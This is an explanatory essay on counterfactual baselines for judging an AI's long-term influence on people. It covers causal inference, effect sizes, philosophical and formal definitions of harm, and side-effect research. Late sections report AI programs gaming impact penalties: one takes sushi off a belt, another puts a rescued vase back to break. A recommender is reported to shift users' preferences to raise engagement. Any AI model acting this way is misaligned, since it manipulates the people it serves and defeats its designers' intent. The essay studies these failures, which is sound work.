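# Counterfactual baselines for judging an AI's cumulative influence on a person

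## Why does judging an AI's influence need a comparison?

A counterfactual baseline is the unobserved course of events that would have happened to the same person had one thing been different. Anyone who claims that months of using an AI made a person more skilled, or lonelier, is comparing what happened with such a baseline, even if they don't say so. Philosophers use the idea to define harm, and statisticians have spent about a century working out how to estimate it, largely for medicines and social programmes.

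An invented student, Ruth, starts a school term with 60 points out of 100 on a maths test. She studies with an AI tutor, a chatbot that explains and sets exercises, and scores 66 on an equally difficult test at the end of term. Her classmates, who resemble her and also started at 60, worked without the AI and finished at 70. Ruth gained 6 points, but that gain includes the effects of everything else that happened to her that term, such as lessons, homework and getting older. Comparing her with her classmates suggests that the AI lowered her final score by 4 points. A before-and-after comparison can also make an AI's influence look worse than it is. If a widower's mood score falls from 60 to 55 over a winter with a companion chatbot, the chatbot seems to have harmed him, even if similar people without it fell to 50.

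Researchers add to the confusion by using "baseline" for two different numbers. Ruth's 60 is a starting measurement, a score taken before exposure begins. The 70 is an estimate of her counterfactual baseline at the end of the term. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who run trials of how access to AI changes human performance. Paskov and colleagues avoid using "baseline" for measurements taken before an intervention, but note that the usage is common. Unlike a starting measurement, a counterfactual baseline can't be looked up, and a before-and-after comparison supplies one only by assuming that Ruth would have stayed at 60 all term.

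### Two outcomes, one of them missing

Statisticians write the comparison with two quantities, which they call potential outcomes. Y(1) is the score Ruth gets at the end of term if she uses the AI, and Y(0) is the score she gets if she does not. The effect of the AI on Ruth is Y(1) − Y(0). She did use it, so Y(1) is 66. Y(0) is a definite enough idea, but no record of it exists, and the figure of 70 comes from other children. If Ruth too would have reached 70, the effect on her is −4. If she would have managed only 63 alone, it is +3. (Whether an effect of −4 amounts to harm depends on what one takes harm to be.)

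Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, used the name "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" for the fact that we cannot observe the same person's outcome both with and without an influence. In his example, a fourth-grader follows either a new year-long arithmetic programme or the standard one, so we can only observe the child's year-end test score under one of them. He contrasts this with a light switch. Someone who flicks it and sees the light come on feels sure that it would otherwise have stayed off. This assumes that nothing else was changing at the time, which would be wrong if the bulb was already flickering. A child changes a good deal between September and June and cannot unlearn a year's arithmetic to try the other programme, so comparing before and after is not much help in judging slow influence on people.

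The definition is also useful because it requires people to specify both sides of the comparison. Holland stresses that an effect is always relative to some alternative. An expert who spoke to Paskov and colleagues gave the example of Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. Programmers already had autocomplete and other aids, so a trial of Copilot against ordinary working practice compares it with those aids rather than with programming unaided. In Ruth's case the alternative is a no-AI baseline, in which she does the same things without the AI.

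Hernán and Robins (2024) add two conditions in their standard textbook, *Causal Inference*. First, the treatment must be specific. In their running example, Zeus might survive a heart transplant under one surgeon and die under another, so "the effect of a transplant" has no single value until someone says which surgeon. Likewise, "the AI" has to mean a particular AI, used in a particular way. Second, a person's outcome must not depend on what other people receive. They point out that educational programmes often break this condition because pupils influence each other. If Ruth's friends start using the AI and stop talking over homework with her, the score she would get without using it herself also changes.

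### Averages, and groups that differ from the start

Although nobody can observe the effect on Ruth, a study can estimate an average effect, which is the mean difference between outcomes with and without the exposure across a group. In symbols, it is E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E stands for the average. The two averages can come from different people. Pupils who use the AI provide some evidence about the first average, and pupils without it provide some evidence about the second. The pupils without it form the comparison group, which stands in for the counterfactual.

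An average effect of zero can hide effects on individuals. In a made-up example, Hernán and Robins list both potential outcomes for 20 members of Zeus's extended family, which are whether each would live or die with a transplant and without one. Ten would die if everyone had a transplant and ten would die if nobody did, so the average effect is zero. Yet the transplant would kill six of them and save six others. An AI tutor with an average effect of zero could likewise be helping half a class and setting back the other half.

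The same family shows how a comparison group can mislead. Suppose that 13 of the 20 receive transplants. Seven of the 13 die (54%), against three of the seven who go without (43%). The transplants look dangerous, although their average effect is zero by construction. The death rates differ because the sicker relatives got the transplants, and seven of those 13 would have died without surgery too. This is confounding, a misleading association that arises when something else affects both the exposure and the outcome.

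Comparisons between people who use an AI and people who don't are prone to confounding, because people mostly choose for themselves whether to use it. A tutor will look worse than it is if struggling pupils are the ones who use it, and better if the keenest pupils are. Matching pupils on their starting measurements helps somewhat, but two pupils can both score 60 when one is catching up after an illness and the other has begun to lose interest. Their next three months would differ with or without a chatbot. Comparing Ruth with her classmates therefore depends heavily on whether they "resemble her" in ways that the starting measurements can miss.

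Random assignment prevents this problem. Suppose a school flips a coin for each of 2,000 pupils, heads for the AI and tails for ordinary study. The coin flip is unrelated to ability, parents or mood, so the two groups will be similar in all of these, and in traits that nobody thought to measure. Hernán and Robins explain why this works by imagining that the staff misread the instructions and gave the treatment to the wrong group. The expected result would be the same, since only chance separated the groups beforehand. The average score in the AI group therefore estimates E[Y(1)] for all 2,000 pupils, and the average in the other group estimates E[Y(0)]. Subtracting the second from the first estimates the average effect.

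Assigning pupils by coin toss has limits. In a small trial, chance alone can leave the groups unbalanced. The coin toss also can't prevent differences that arise after assignment. Pupils drop out, and some of those assigned to ordinary study will use a chatbot at home. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected this kind of cheating to be a bigger problem than in a drug trial, where people who aren't given the drug probably can't get it.

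### What an effect of 0.2 SD means

Maths tests and loneliness questionnaires are scored on different scales. To compare results across them, researchers divide the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out the scores are. When scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. If the SD on Ruth's test is 20 points, a gap of 4 points is 0.2 SD.

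On a bell curve, a gain of 0.2 SD moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 58th, and a loss of 0.2 SD moves the same pupil to about the 42nd. The two groups still overlap almost entirely. A pupil picked at random from the higher-scoring group will outscore one picked at random from the other group about 56 times in 100.

An effect of 0.2 SD is small by the psychologist Jacob Cohen's old rule of thumb. In *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, Kraft (2020) argues that this rule is wrong for schools because it came from a handful of small, tightly controlled laboratory experiments, largely on undergraduates. He collected 1,942 effects on standardised tests from 747 randomised trials of education programmes, found a median of 0.10 SD, and proposed that effects of at least 0.20 SD be considered large.

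Another yardstick is ordinary growth. Hill, Bloom and colleagues (2007), in *Empirical Benchmarks for Interpreting Effect Sizes in Research*, used national data from seven reading tests to work out how far American pupils progress in a normal year:

| Transition | Normal yearly gain in reading | 0.2 SD as a share of that gain |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 1 to 2 | 0.97 SD | about a fifth |
| Grade 5 to 6 | 0.32 SD | about three-fifths |
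| Grade 11 to 12 | 0.06 SD | more than three times |

The bottom row mostly reflects how little reading scores rise in late adolescence, which is a good reason to distrust any conversion of effects into "months of learning" that ignores age. The top row matters more for judging AI, because a seven-year-old who gains nearly a full SD in a year with an AI tutor has made the progress that seven-year-olds ordinarily make.

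The size of a gap in SDs also depends on how much the scores vary. In a class whose scores have an SD of only 10 points, Ruth's 4-point gap becomes 0.4 SD, though nobody has learned any more or less. Kraft therefore tells readers to expect larger effect sizes from more uniform samples.

### When the exposure is a history

Cumulative influence comes from use that can vary over the term, which the all-or-nothing comparison so far leaves out. Ruth might use the tutor daily in September, forget about it in October and rely on it heavily before the exam. Statisticians treat this exposure as a history, with a 1 for each week she uses the AI and a 0 for each week she does not. A 12-week term allows 2¹², or 4,096, such histories, and comparing any two of them defines a different effect.

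Hernán and Robins conclude that an exposure that varies over time has no single effect until someone names the two histories to compare. Ruth's −4 comes from the obvious pair, "every week" against "never". A parent deciding whether to take the tutor away at half-term needs to compare six weeks on and six off with twelve weeks on. Some histories follow a rule. In the book's medical example, doctors start HIV treatment only once a patient's count of a certain immune cell drops. A similar rule for Ruth would be to use the AI only after her marks slip.

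Adding up the dose, meaning a person's total exposure in time, messages or months, is not enough either. A pupil who uses the tutor for the first six weeks and a pupil who uses it for the last six have the same total, but the first learns the basics with help and then has to manage alone, while the second learns the basics alone. There is no reason to assume that their outcomes will be the same.

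The AI also changes over a long history. Companies update models during studies, often without announcing it, and one expert told Paskov and colleagues that a three-month study could be "comparing apples and oranges". Personalisation makes this worse. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), a paper on why people respond differently to chatbots, notes that after hundreds of exchanges, users assigned to nominally the same AI may no longer be using equivalent systems.

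The comparison also depends on which outcome is measured and when. Kraft finds that effects tend to be larger straight after a programme than months or years later, and often two to four times larger on tests that researchers design to fit the programme than on broad state tests. A test of an AI's influence can also allow or forbid use of the AI. Suppose that in the same week Ruth scores 85 with the tutor open, against her classmates' 70. She is now 15 points ahead, but her unaided performance, what she can do when the AI is not available, is still 4 points behind. Anyone asking whether the tutor helped therefore has to specify what it helped her do and by when.

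### Why one conversation cannot show a slow change

Many evaluations of chatbots look at single conversations. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) says most research on AI emotional support does the same. *The User-In-Context Framework* notes that a ten-minute session fixes the dose near zero. Such a session can show how people react to a first encounter, but very little about how they react to the fiftieth.

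*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google and co-authors, makes the fullest case for measuring effects over longer periods. It defines longitudinal effects as those that grow, or only appear, as the interaction continues, including the gradual loss of skills that people hand over to a machine. In its main illustration, a user refers to depressive thoughts ten times. This may be curiosity if it happens within one chat, but may point to something more dangerous if it is spread over ten weekly chats, even though the amount of text is about the same. An evaluator who reads each weekly chat separately sees only one of the ten references.

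Short trials can also miss a cumulative loss for statistical reasons. Suppose that each session with an AI lowers some skill by 0.005 SD and that the losses add up, which real losses may not do. After 40 sessions the loss is 0.2 SD. By the usual formula, a randomised trial of all 40 sessions needs about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the loss, while a trial of one session needs about 630,000. Testers who run the one-session trial with a few hundred people will almost certainly find nothing, even though the skill declines with repeated use.

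Watching for longer does not remove the need for a comparison, however. The user with ten worrying chats may be getting worse because of the chatbot, or may be turning to the chatbot because a marriage is ending. Ten weekly readings from one person show the change in more detail than a reading before and after, but they still don't show what caused it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends that studies take starting measurements, repeat their assessments, and distinguish association from causation, which repeated assessments cannot do by themselves.

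Mitchell and colleagues accept this. They want researchers to treat the AI as an intervention and measure its effects on people, but they find flaws in every available method. Logs of everyday use cover many people in natural conditions but cannot establish cause. Simulated users put no one at risk but cannot reveal dangers missing from the training data of the model that plays them. Randomised trials can isolate cause, but participants drop out, or behave differently because they know they are being recorded. The controlled studies that the paper describes also last only three to twelve weeks, while some people have been talking to chatbots since 2022.

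## Is a person harmed whenever they end up worse off than without the AI?

Many philosophers would say yes. On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone if they would have been better off had it not happened. If Ruth scored 66 with the AI tutor but would have scored 70 without it, the tutor harmed her, assuming a higher score is better for her.

Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, came to the question through John Stuart Mill's principle that the state may forbid conduct only when it harms others. Applying or criticising that principle requires knowing what "harm" means. Feinberg (1986), in *Wrongful Life and the Counterfactual Element in Harming*, treats being worse off than one would otherwise have been as one condition of being harmed. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defends a more exact version, in which an event is harmful overall if the person is better off in the closest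 possible world without it, meaning the imagined course of events that differs least from the real one. Life-saving surgery is harmful in one respect, because surgeons cut the patient open, but it isn't harmful overall, because it leaves the patient better off.

The account also explains why Ruth's starting measurement is the wrong thing to compare with. Johansson and Risberg's *A Simple Analysis of Harm* gives the example of a boy recovering from a long illness whose mother secretly gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms permanent. He ends up as well as he was before the drug, but she has obviously harmed him, because he was about to get better. Children learning maths are also about to get better, so an AI could harm them without leaving them below their starting measurement.

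### If another chatbot would have done the same

Suppose Tom talks every evening to a companion chatbot that encourages him to cancel plans. After a year, he has lost touch with his friends. If he had not installed the chatbot, he would have installed a rival with the same effect. So he is no worse off than he would have been without it, and on the counterfactual account the chatbot did not harm him. The rival did not harm him either, because he never used it.

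Philosophers call this preemption. In Ben Bradley's version, Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. Feinberg describes a boy who is falling from a cliff to certain death when he touches a wire that an electric company has negligently left live. Feinberg holds that the company harmed the boy, but that the harm counts for little because he lost perhaps a second of life. In a similar case in 1932, an American court called the lost life "too short to be given pecuniary allowance".

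Hanna accepts that the heart attack was not harmful overall (unless it hurt more than the cannonball would have). In Hanna's view it was still harmful in one respect, because it belongs to a group of events that together took away Batman's future. Hanna takes this idea from the philosopher Neil Feit, who argues that several events can jointly harm someone even when no single one makes a difference. This seems right about Tom, whose friendships would have survived in a market without such apps, but not if he had deleted just one.

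The reply works less well when the same agent is responsible for both alternatives. In a case that Hanna takes from Alastair Norcross, a man with a violent temper chokes a philosopher, whom he would have dismembered if not for anger management. The counterfactual account implies that the choking benefited the philosopher. A company could use the same reasoning to defend an app that keeps people talking for three hours a day, if it would otherwise have released one that kept them talking for six. Hanna therefore proposes that, for free acts, we compare how the victim fares with how they would have fared if the agent had not freely done anything of that type. The agent's most basic intention determines the type, so the company's app has to be compared with no attempt to hook users. This rule requires an agent with intentions and free choices, which makes it easier to apply to the company than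 to its chatbot.

### When the AI could have helped

Suppose Ruth's tutor detected for weeks that she was struggling with fractions and could have set extra exercises, but never did. With those exercises, she would have scored 72. The counterfactual account seems to imply that the tutor harmed her by not setting them. By the same reasoning, every neighbour who could have taught her fractions but didn't also harmed her.

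In Bradley's example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then keeps them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, but it sounds odd to say that Batman harmed him. Hanna replies that the account is less sweeping than it looks, because it compares what happened with what would most likely have happened instead. If Batman only toyed with the idea of a present, the closest world in which he doesn't decide against it may be one where he never thinks of it, and Robin still gets nothing. If he had firmly decided to hand over the clubs and someone talked him out of it, Hanna thinks his change of mind did harm Robin slightly. Likewise, a company that never built a fractions feature is in a different position from one that built it and switched it off the week before term. These judgments depend heavily on which world counts as closest, and nobody has a way to measure that.

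The counterfactual account has a separate problem with failures to benefit, because an action can help someone and still leave them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Suppose that a pupil would score 70 alone, 73 with a free AI tutor and 76 with the paid version, and that the school would have bought the paid version if it had not installed the free one. The free tutor raised the pupil's score, but installing it counts as harmful on the counterfactual account. Johansson and Risberg press this objection with a case in which Batman gives Robin a very good set of golf clubs when he would otherwise have given him an excellent one.

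Hanna's general defence is that people tend to moralise harm, seeing it more readily in acts they already think wrong. He thinks a harm can be real without giving anyone a strong reason to avoid it. This view is consistent, but it makes "the AI harmed her" a much weaker accusation than it sounds.

### Bad states instead of missed alternatives

The main rival is the causal account, on which harming someone means causing them to be in a bad state. Some versions make no comparison at all. *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?* (Harman 2004) discusses acts that determine who will exist. Some of these acts seem to harm the people they bring into existence, even though those people are not worse off, because they would otherwise not have lived. If causing pain or disease is enough for harm, no comparison with another life is necessary.

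On this account, the chatbot harmed Tom because it caused his isolation, which is a bad state, and the rival is irrelevant. The free tutor did no harm, because scoring 73 is not a bad state. But scoring 66 is not a bad state either, so the account has trouble explaining how Ruth could have been harmed. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives the example of someone who steals half of a lottery jackpot, which leaves the winner rich but still harms them. The paper adds that formal definitions of causation rely on counterfactuals, so the word "cause" brings back the comparison with what would otherwise have happened.

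Johansson and Risberg reject both accounts. They define harming a person as adversely affecting their well-being, and do not analyse "adversely affecting" further. It is unclear whether Batman harmed Robin by keeping the clubs, and they count it in favour of their definition that it leaves the case unclear. Their definition may well be the most accurate description of how people use the word, but it helps a researcher very little in deciding what to compare Ruth's 66 with.

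### Making the comparison part of the question

Richens and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind and two other companies, turned the counterfactual account into a formula. They don't try to find the one correct comparison. Whoever asks about harm has to name a default action, and the answer is relative to it. In the notation used for Ruth's scores, the harm done by an action is:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

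The sum runs over every possible value of y′ (for continuous outcomes it becomes an integral).

- a is the action taken, here giving Ruth the AI tutor, and ā is the default action, here ordinary study.
- x is the context, which the action cannot change, such as her starting measurement.
- y is what actually happened, a score of 66.
- Y(ā) is the score she would have had under the default, and y′ is one value that it might take.
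- P is the probability of that value, given everything known about what did happen. It has to come from a causal model, a set of equations for how actions and background factors produce outcomes.
- U is utility, how good the result is for Ruth by her own preferences.
- max{0, …} keeps the difference when she would have been better off under the default and replaces it with zero when she would not.

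Suppose that utility is Ruth's score, and that she was equally likely to have reached 70 or 63 alone. She loses 4 points in the first case and none in the second, so the expected harm is half of 4, or 2 points. The expected benefit, calculated the same way, is half of 3, or 1.5 points. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. For Ruth that is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. The average effect is only this difference, which stays the same if benefit and harm grow by equal amounts.

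### Two tutors with the same pass rate

Take 100 students, of whom 50 would pass an exam without AI. With tutor A, 10 who would have failed pass, and nobody who would have passed fails. With tutor B, 20 who would have failed pass, and 10 who would have passed fail. Counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, with no AI as the default:

| | Passes | Average effect | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
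| Tutor A | 60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Tutor B | 60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Tutor B caused 10 students to fail and tutor A harmed no one, but a school that looks only at pass rates has no reason to prefer either. A randomised trial of each tutor would find 60 passes with the tutor and 50 without, and the trial alone could only set limits on how many students were harmed.

The example follows one about two medicines in Richens and colleagues. A disease kills half of untreated patients. One drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while the other cures 80% and kills the remaining 20% through an allergic reaction. With either drug, 80% of patients survive, but the second kills some people who would have recovered untreated. If the allergy is unrelated to natural resistance to the disease, these people make up 10% of all patients.

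To let a decision-maker weigh such harms, the paper subtracts λ times the harm from the utility, where λ ("harm aversion") expresses how much worse it is to cause a loss than to miss an equal gain. The value of λ can't be derived from statistics. If it is above zero, tutor A is the better choice. If tutor B instead rescued 25 students and still caused 10 to fail, its pass rate would be 65%, and the school should choose B only if λ is below 0.5.

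The penalty can matter a lot in practice. In the paper's model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, a dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the benefit to symptoms by only 2%. The 90% figure depends on the model's assumptions about how each treated patient would have fared untreated, which no trial observes.

### A default level of well-being

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define harm relative to a default utility, a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if the outcome falls below that level and taking that action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

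Their test for "caused" is looser than asking what would have happened otherwise, because it also lets the analyst hold some facts as they actually were while changing the action. In Tom's case, one such fact is that the rival app never isolated him. If we hold that fixed and remove the chatbot, Tom keeps his friends. So the chatbot caused his isolation, and if keeping one's friends is the default, it harmed him. Robin, as most people would expect, was not harmed by ending up without the golf clubs. He had no claim to them, so the default is having no clubs, and he did not fall below it.

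Beckers and colleagues object that comparing against a default action excuses accidents. A doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. The obvious default is to follow the guidelines, which is what the doctor did, so the prescription doesn't count as harmful. Richens and colleagues answer that a default is only a point of comparison and need not be the recommended act. Anyone who wants to know whether the drug hurt the patient should compare it with no drug. This answer is fair, but it makes the judgment of harm depend even more on which default is chosen.

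The two groups also disagree about which facts to hold fixed. Richens and colleagues can get the same verdict on Tom by counting only the chatbot's direct effect on him and ignoring its effect on whether he installs the rival. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets the analyst choose causal paths to suit the result. The reply is that Beckers and colleagues' own test counts too many acts as harmful. Suppose an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper would have shot the soldier during a rescue attempt, and a second shoots him because no one attempts a rescue. The soldier would have died either way. But if the analyst holds fixed that the first sniper did not fire, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the officer's decision counts as harmful.

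This dispute affects whether tutor A harmed anyone. Beckers and colleagues let any available alternative serve as the contrast. If the school could have used either tutor and passing is the default utility, then tutor A harmed every student who failed with it and would have passed with B. That is at least 10 students, because B rescues 20 and A rescued at most 10 of those, and it could be as many as 20. Richens and colleagues would reach the same count only if someone named tutor B as the default. So only tutor B harms anyone compared with no AI, but tutor A also harms students compared with the best tutor available for each of them.

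A default action is probably more useful for estimating an influence over months, because a comparison group can carry it out. It can also be a policy that responds to events, which helps when the alternative changes over time. The other definition seems better suited to disputes over responsibility for one person's injury, where the parties know roughly what happened and argue about what the victim was entitled to expect.

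### Who may choose the default?

Neither definition includes a rule for choosing its default. Richens and colleagues leave the choice to whoever is asking, and Beckers and colleagues say that reasonable people can disagree about it. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a hospital that reads brain scans with an AI system that is more accurate overall than human doctors. The system misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what would have happened under a human diagnosis, which would probably have saved the patient. The hospital compares it with what could have happened under its policy of using the system, which is the best policy for patients as a whole. The family and the hospital could therefore disagree about whether there was harm even if they agreed on all the facts.

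Norcross concludes that when people call an act harmful, they are comparing it with whatever alternative is salient in the conversation. He thinks harm therefore has no fundamental role in ethics. Johansson and Risberg find this view hard to reconcile with the importance of harm, since a person deciding what to do must either act or not, whatever the context. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the ordinary counterfactual account against Norcross and maintains that some acts are simply harmful. Thieme takes a middle position in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, arguing that a person's situation raises particular questions about their good and that these questions determine which alternatives are relevant.

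The choice of baseline is partly ethical. Feinberg suggested in a footnote that the test should perhaps compare the victim's situation with what it would have been if the other person had acted as they should have. Beckers and colleagues make a similar point using a customer who leaves no tip. This looks like harm in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in much of Europe, even though the waiter loses the same sum. Bradley and Hanna would resist building duties into the definition of harm, because a falling boulder hurts a person just as much if nobody pushed it. But they, too, need to explain which alternative to use for comparison when an agent could have done several things.

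The people who choose the baseline often have an interest in the answer. A companion-app company would like to be compared with its worst competitor. A school that has replaced its maths teacher with an AI tutor would rather be compared with a school that has no maths teaching. If a pupil scores 66 with the tutor, and would have scored 70 with the teacher and 50 with neither, she has lost 4 points compared with having the teacher and gained 16 compared with having neither. Trials could estimate the average of both differences across many pupils. Her parents and the public should also have a say in whether the school owed her a teacher, because the school saved a salary by replacing one.

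## Which life without the AI should be compared over months or years?

Life without the AI can mean several things. To judge how two years with a chatbot affected a woman, one could compare her with how she was before she first used it, how she would be today if she had never used it, or how she will be if she deletes it tonight. Researchers who study the side effects of AI systems face the same choice. They want a program to do its task while disturbing everything else as little as possible, and they need a baseline to measure that disturbance against.

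Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, worked with programs that learn by trial and error to collect reward. At each step the program receives:

task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

Here d measures how far the world has moved from the baseline state, and β sets the price of that distance. They compared three baselines, each of which has a counterpart for a person:

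- **Starting state:** the world when the program began. For a person, this is who they were before they used the AI.
- **Inaction from the start:** the world as it would be now if the program had never acted. For a person, this is who they would be now without any AI use.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the world as it would be if the program had skipped only its latest action. For a person, this is what would happen if the AI stopped now.

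### How each baseline goes wrong

Using the starting state as the baseline holds the program responsible for changes it did not cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, set in a grid world, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer while the program moves to a goal square. With this baseline and two of the three distance measures they tried, the program learned to take the sushi off the belt, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change. Before-and-after comparisons of people have the same fault, since adolescence causes much of the change in a chatbot user between the ages of eleven and fourteen.

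Inaction from the start solves this problem, since the customer would also eat the sushi if the program did nothing. But this baseline creates another problem, called offsetting. In a second test, the program earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt. The vase would have broken without the program, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. In most versions of this test, the program collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. An app trained this way might help a man give up smoking and then coax him back to cigarettes.

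Comparing the ex-smoker with the smoker he would have been gives a researcher a sensible measure of the app's influence. Offsetting becomes a problem mainly when a developer trains the app to keep that difference small.

Offsetting an earlier effect is sometimes good. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. It ought to close the door behind it, because the open door was only a means to the task. A tutor that gives full solutions in September and withdraws them by November does something similar. But Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, warn that reversing old changes can do severe harm, because people may have made decisions based on them. If a chatbot persuaded a woman to move to Leeds three years ago and her husband has since found work there, moving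 her back would not give her the life she would have had without the chatbot.

Stepwise inaction removes the incentive to offset, and it passed both the sushi and the vase tests with every distance measure. But in its simplest form it misses delayed effects. For example, putting a vase on a conveyor belt does no damage until the vase reaches the end. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two simulated futures, one with the action and one without it, with the program inactive from then on in both.

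Even this leaves a gap, which Krakovna described in a later post, *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (published as Vika, 2020). A program accelerates a car towards a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. It receives a penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so the program has no further reason to stop. Similarly, suppose a chatbot talks a student out of applying to university in March. From April onwards, not applying is the default, so a month-by-month comparison no longer counts the student's failure to apply against the chatbot, even if there is still time to apply.

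Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If a program stops steering on a winding road, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that comparing the program's actions with doing nothing would therefore not penalize it for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would spill it anyway. Lindner and colleagues add that inaction from the start is no safer if the program took over a moving car. Similarly, a widower whose companion chatbot has become his only company might be unable to cope if it vanished tonight. Compared with that, almost anything the chatbot does looks good, including discouraging him from meeting people. A fairer comparison would be a gradual handover to human company, much as a safer default for the car would be to follow the road. Krakovna and colleagues concede that it is hard to define such defaults in a way that works for every task.

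Kanwal and Tran (2026) note in *Constructive Alignment* that comparing with no intervention is not enough when someone's existing path contains harm, such as addiction. Krakovna's answer to a similar worry was that a baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen, and is used to filter out what the program did not cause. This seems right, but someone still has to decide whether the difference from the baseline is good, as with the default action in definitions of harm.

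### Ten weeks with a writing assistant

Omar, an invented trainee, takes a ten-week writing course. His unaided skill starts at 50 points and would grow by one point a week if he did the work himself. Instead an AI drafts for him, his unaided skill stays at 50, and he scores 58 with the AI's help.

| End of week | Unaided skill if he had never used AI | Actual unaided skill | Score with AI | Loss if the AI stopped now | Aided score compared with never using AI | Unaided skill compared with never using AI |
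|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 58 | 8 | +8 | 0 |
| 4 | 54 | 50 | 58 | 8 | +4 | −4 |
| 8 | 58 | 50 | 58 | 8 | 0 | −8 |
| 10 | 60 | 50 | 58 | 8 | −2 | −10 |

Measured against stepwise inaction, the AI adds 8 points in week ten, as it did at the beginning. Measured against inaction from the start, Omar is 2 points worse off with the AI open and 10 points worse off without it. Measured against his starting state, he is 8 points better off with the AI and no different without it, so this comparison doesn't show the loss either.

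Dependence can therefore look like benefit. Suppose Omar's unaided skill had fallen to 45 while his aided score stayed at 58. Switching off the AI would now lower his score by 13 points instead of 8, so the AI would seem more valuable because his skill had declined. A company measures something close to this drop when it asks users how badly they would manage without its product.

The 8 points are real, though, and if Omar has a report due tomorrow, he will write a better one with the AI. Stepwise inaction suits that decision, while inaction from the start is better for judging what the AI has done to him. To decide about next term, he needs to look further ahead. If he stops using the AI now and again gains a point a week, he will reach 58 unaided after eight weeks and then score higher than he does now with the AI.

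An evaluator can also find the hidden loss by looking ahead to the end of the course. For each week, imagine two versions of Omar who have used the AI up to then. One uses it for that week and then stops, and the other stops just before. By the end of the course, the first version's unaided skill is one point lower. The ten weekly differences add up to 10 points, the same loss found by comparison with inaction from the start. The sum would equal the total loss even if some weeks mattered more than others, because each comparison begins where the previous one ended. An evaluator who checks only the score at the end of each week would miss this loss.

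The longer the period, the harder it is to estimate what a person's life would have been like without the AI. Lindner and colleagues point out that in a world sensitive to small disturbances, almost any action leads to a different state than doing nothing would. After five years without the chatbot, Omar might have a different job or partner for reasons that have little to do with writing. Many of these chance differences average out when we compare groups, but not when we look at Omar alone.

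### When the AI changes what people want

Omar presumably wants to write well throughout the course, but over months people's wants also change without any AI. For *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of whether AI assistants keep up with changing users, researchers surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks to find out how often life events alter everyday preferences. Partly based on the results, they gave each event in the lives of the test's simulated users a 15% chance of changing what the user wants. Anyone judging an AI's influence on a person's wants has to separate it from changes like these.

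Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to estimate how recommenders, the software that chooses which posts or videos people see, change users' preferences. They trained a neural network on records of what a recommender had shown each user and what the user picked. The network estimates the user's current preferences, and an assumed rule about how people choose turns that estimate into a prediction of the next pick. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they had it offer items to this model of the user, simulated the user's pick, added the pick to the user's history and repeated the process.

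They also needed to estimate how preferences would have changed without the recommender. Ideally, they would observe people who could see and take in everything available, but such people don't exist. Instead, they used a recommender that offers items at random and called the resulting changes "natural" preference shifts. This removes deliberate steering, but it is an odd picture of life without a recommender, where people would more likely ask their friends what to watch.

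Carroll and colleagues list some "safe shifts" in preferences, which they trust not to be especially problematic, and flag changes that differ greatly from them, rather than trying to define harmful changes directly. One candidate is no change from the user's initial preferences, which is the starting-state baseline applied to wants. Another is the natural shift, which approximates inaction from the start. To measure the difference, they compare how much a user values the items they pick now with how much the same user would have valued those items after a safe shift. A large gap means that the user enjoys things they would not have enjoyed after a safe shift.

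They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. The table gives the average total value of the items that users picked, judged by three sets of preferences:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimises the next pick | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Optimises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
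| Long-term, with a penalty for unsafe shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender looks best to the users whose preferences it has changed. It moved them towards preferences that were easier to satisfy because they made the users' choices more predictable. Those choices had negative value when judged by the preferences the users would otherwise have developed. The penalty largely prevented this, but it also reduced engagement by about 30%, a reduction that Carroll and colleagues call slight.

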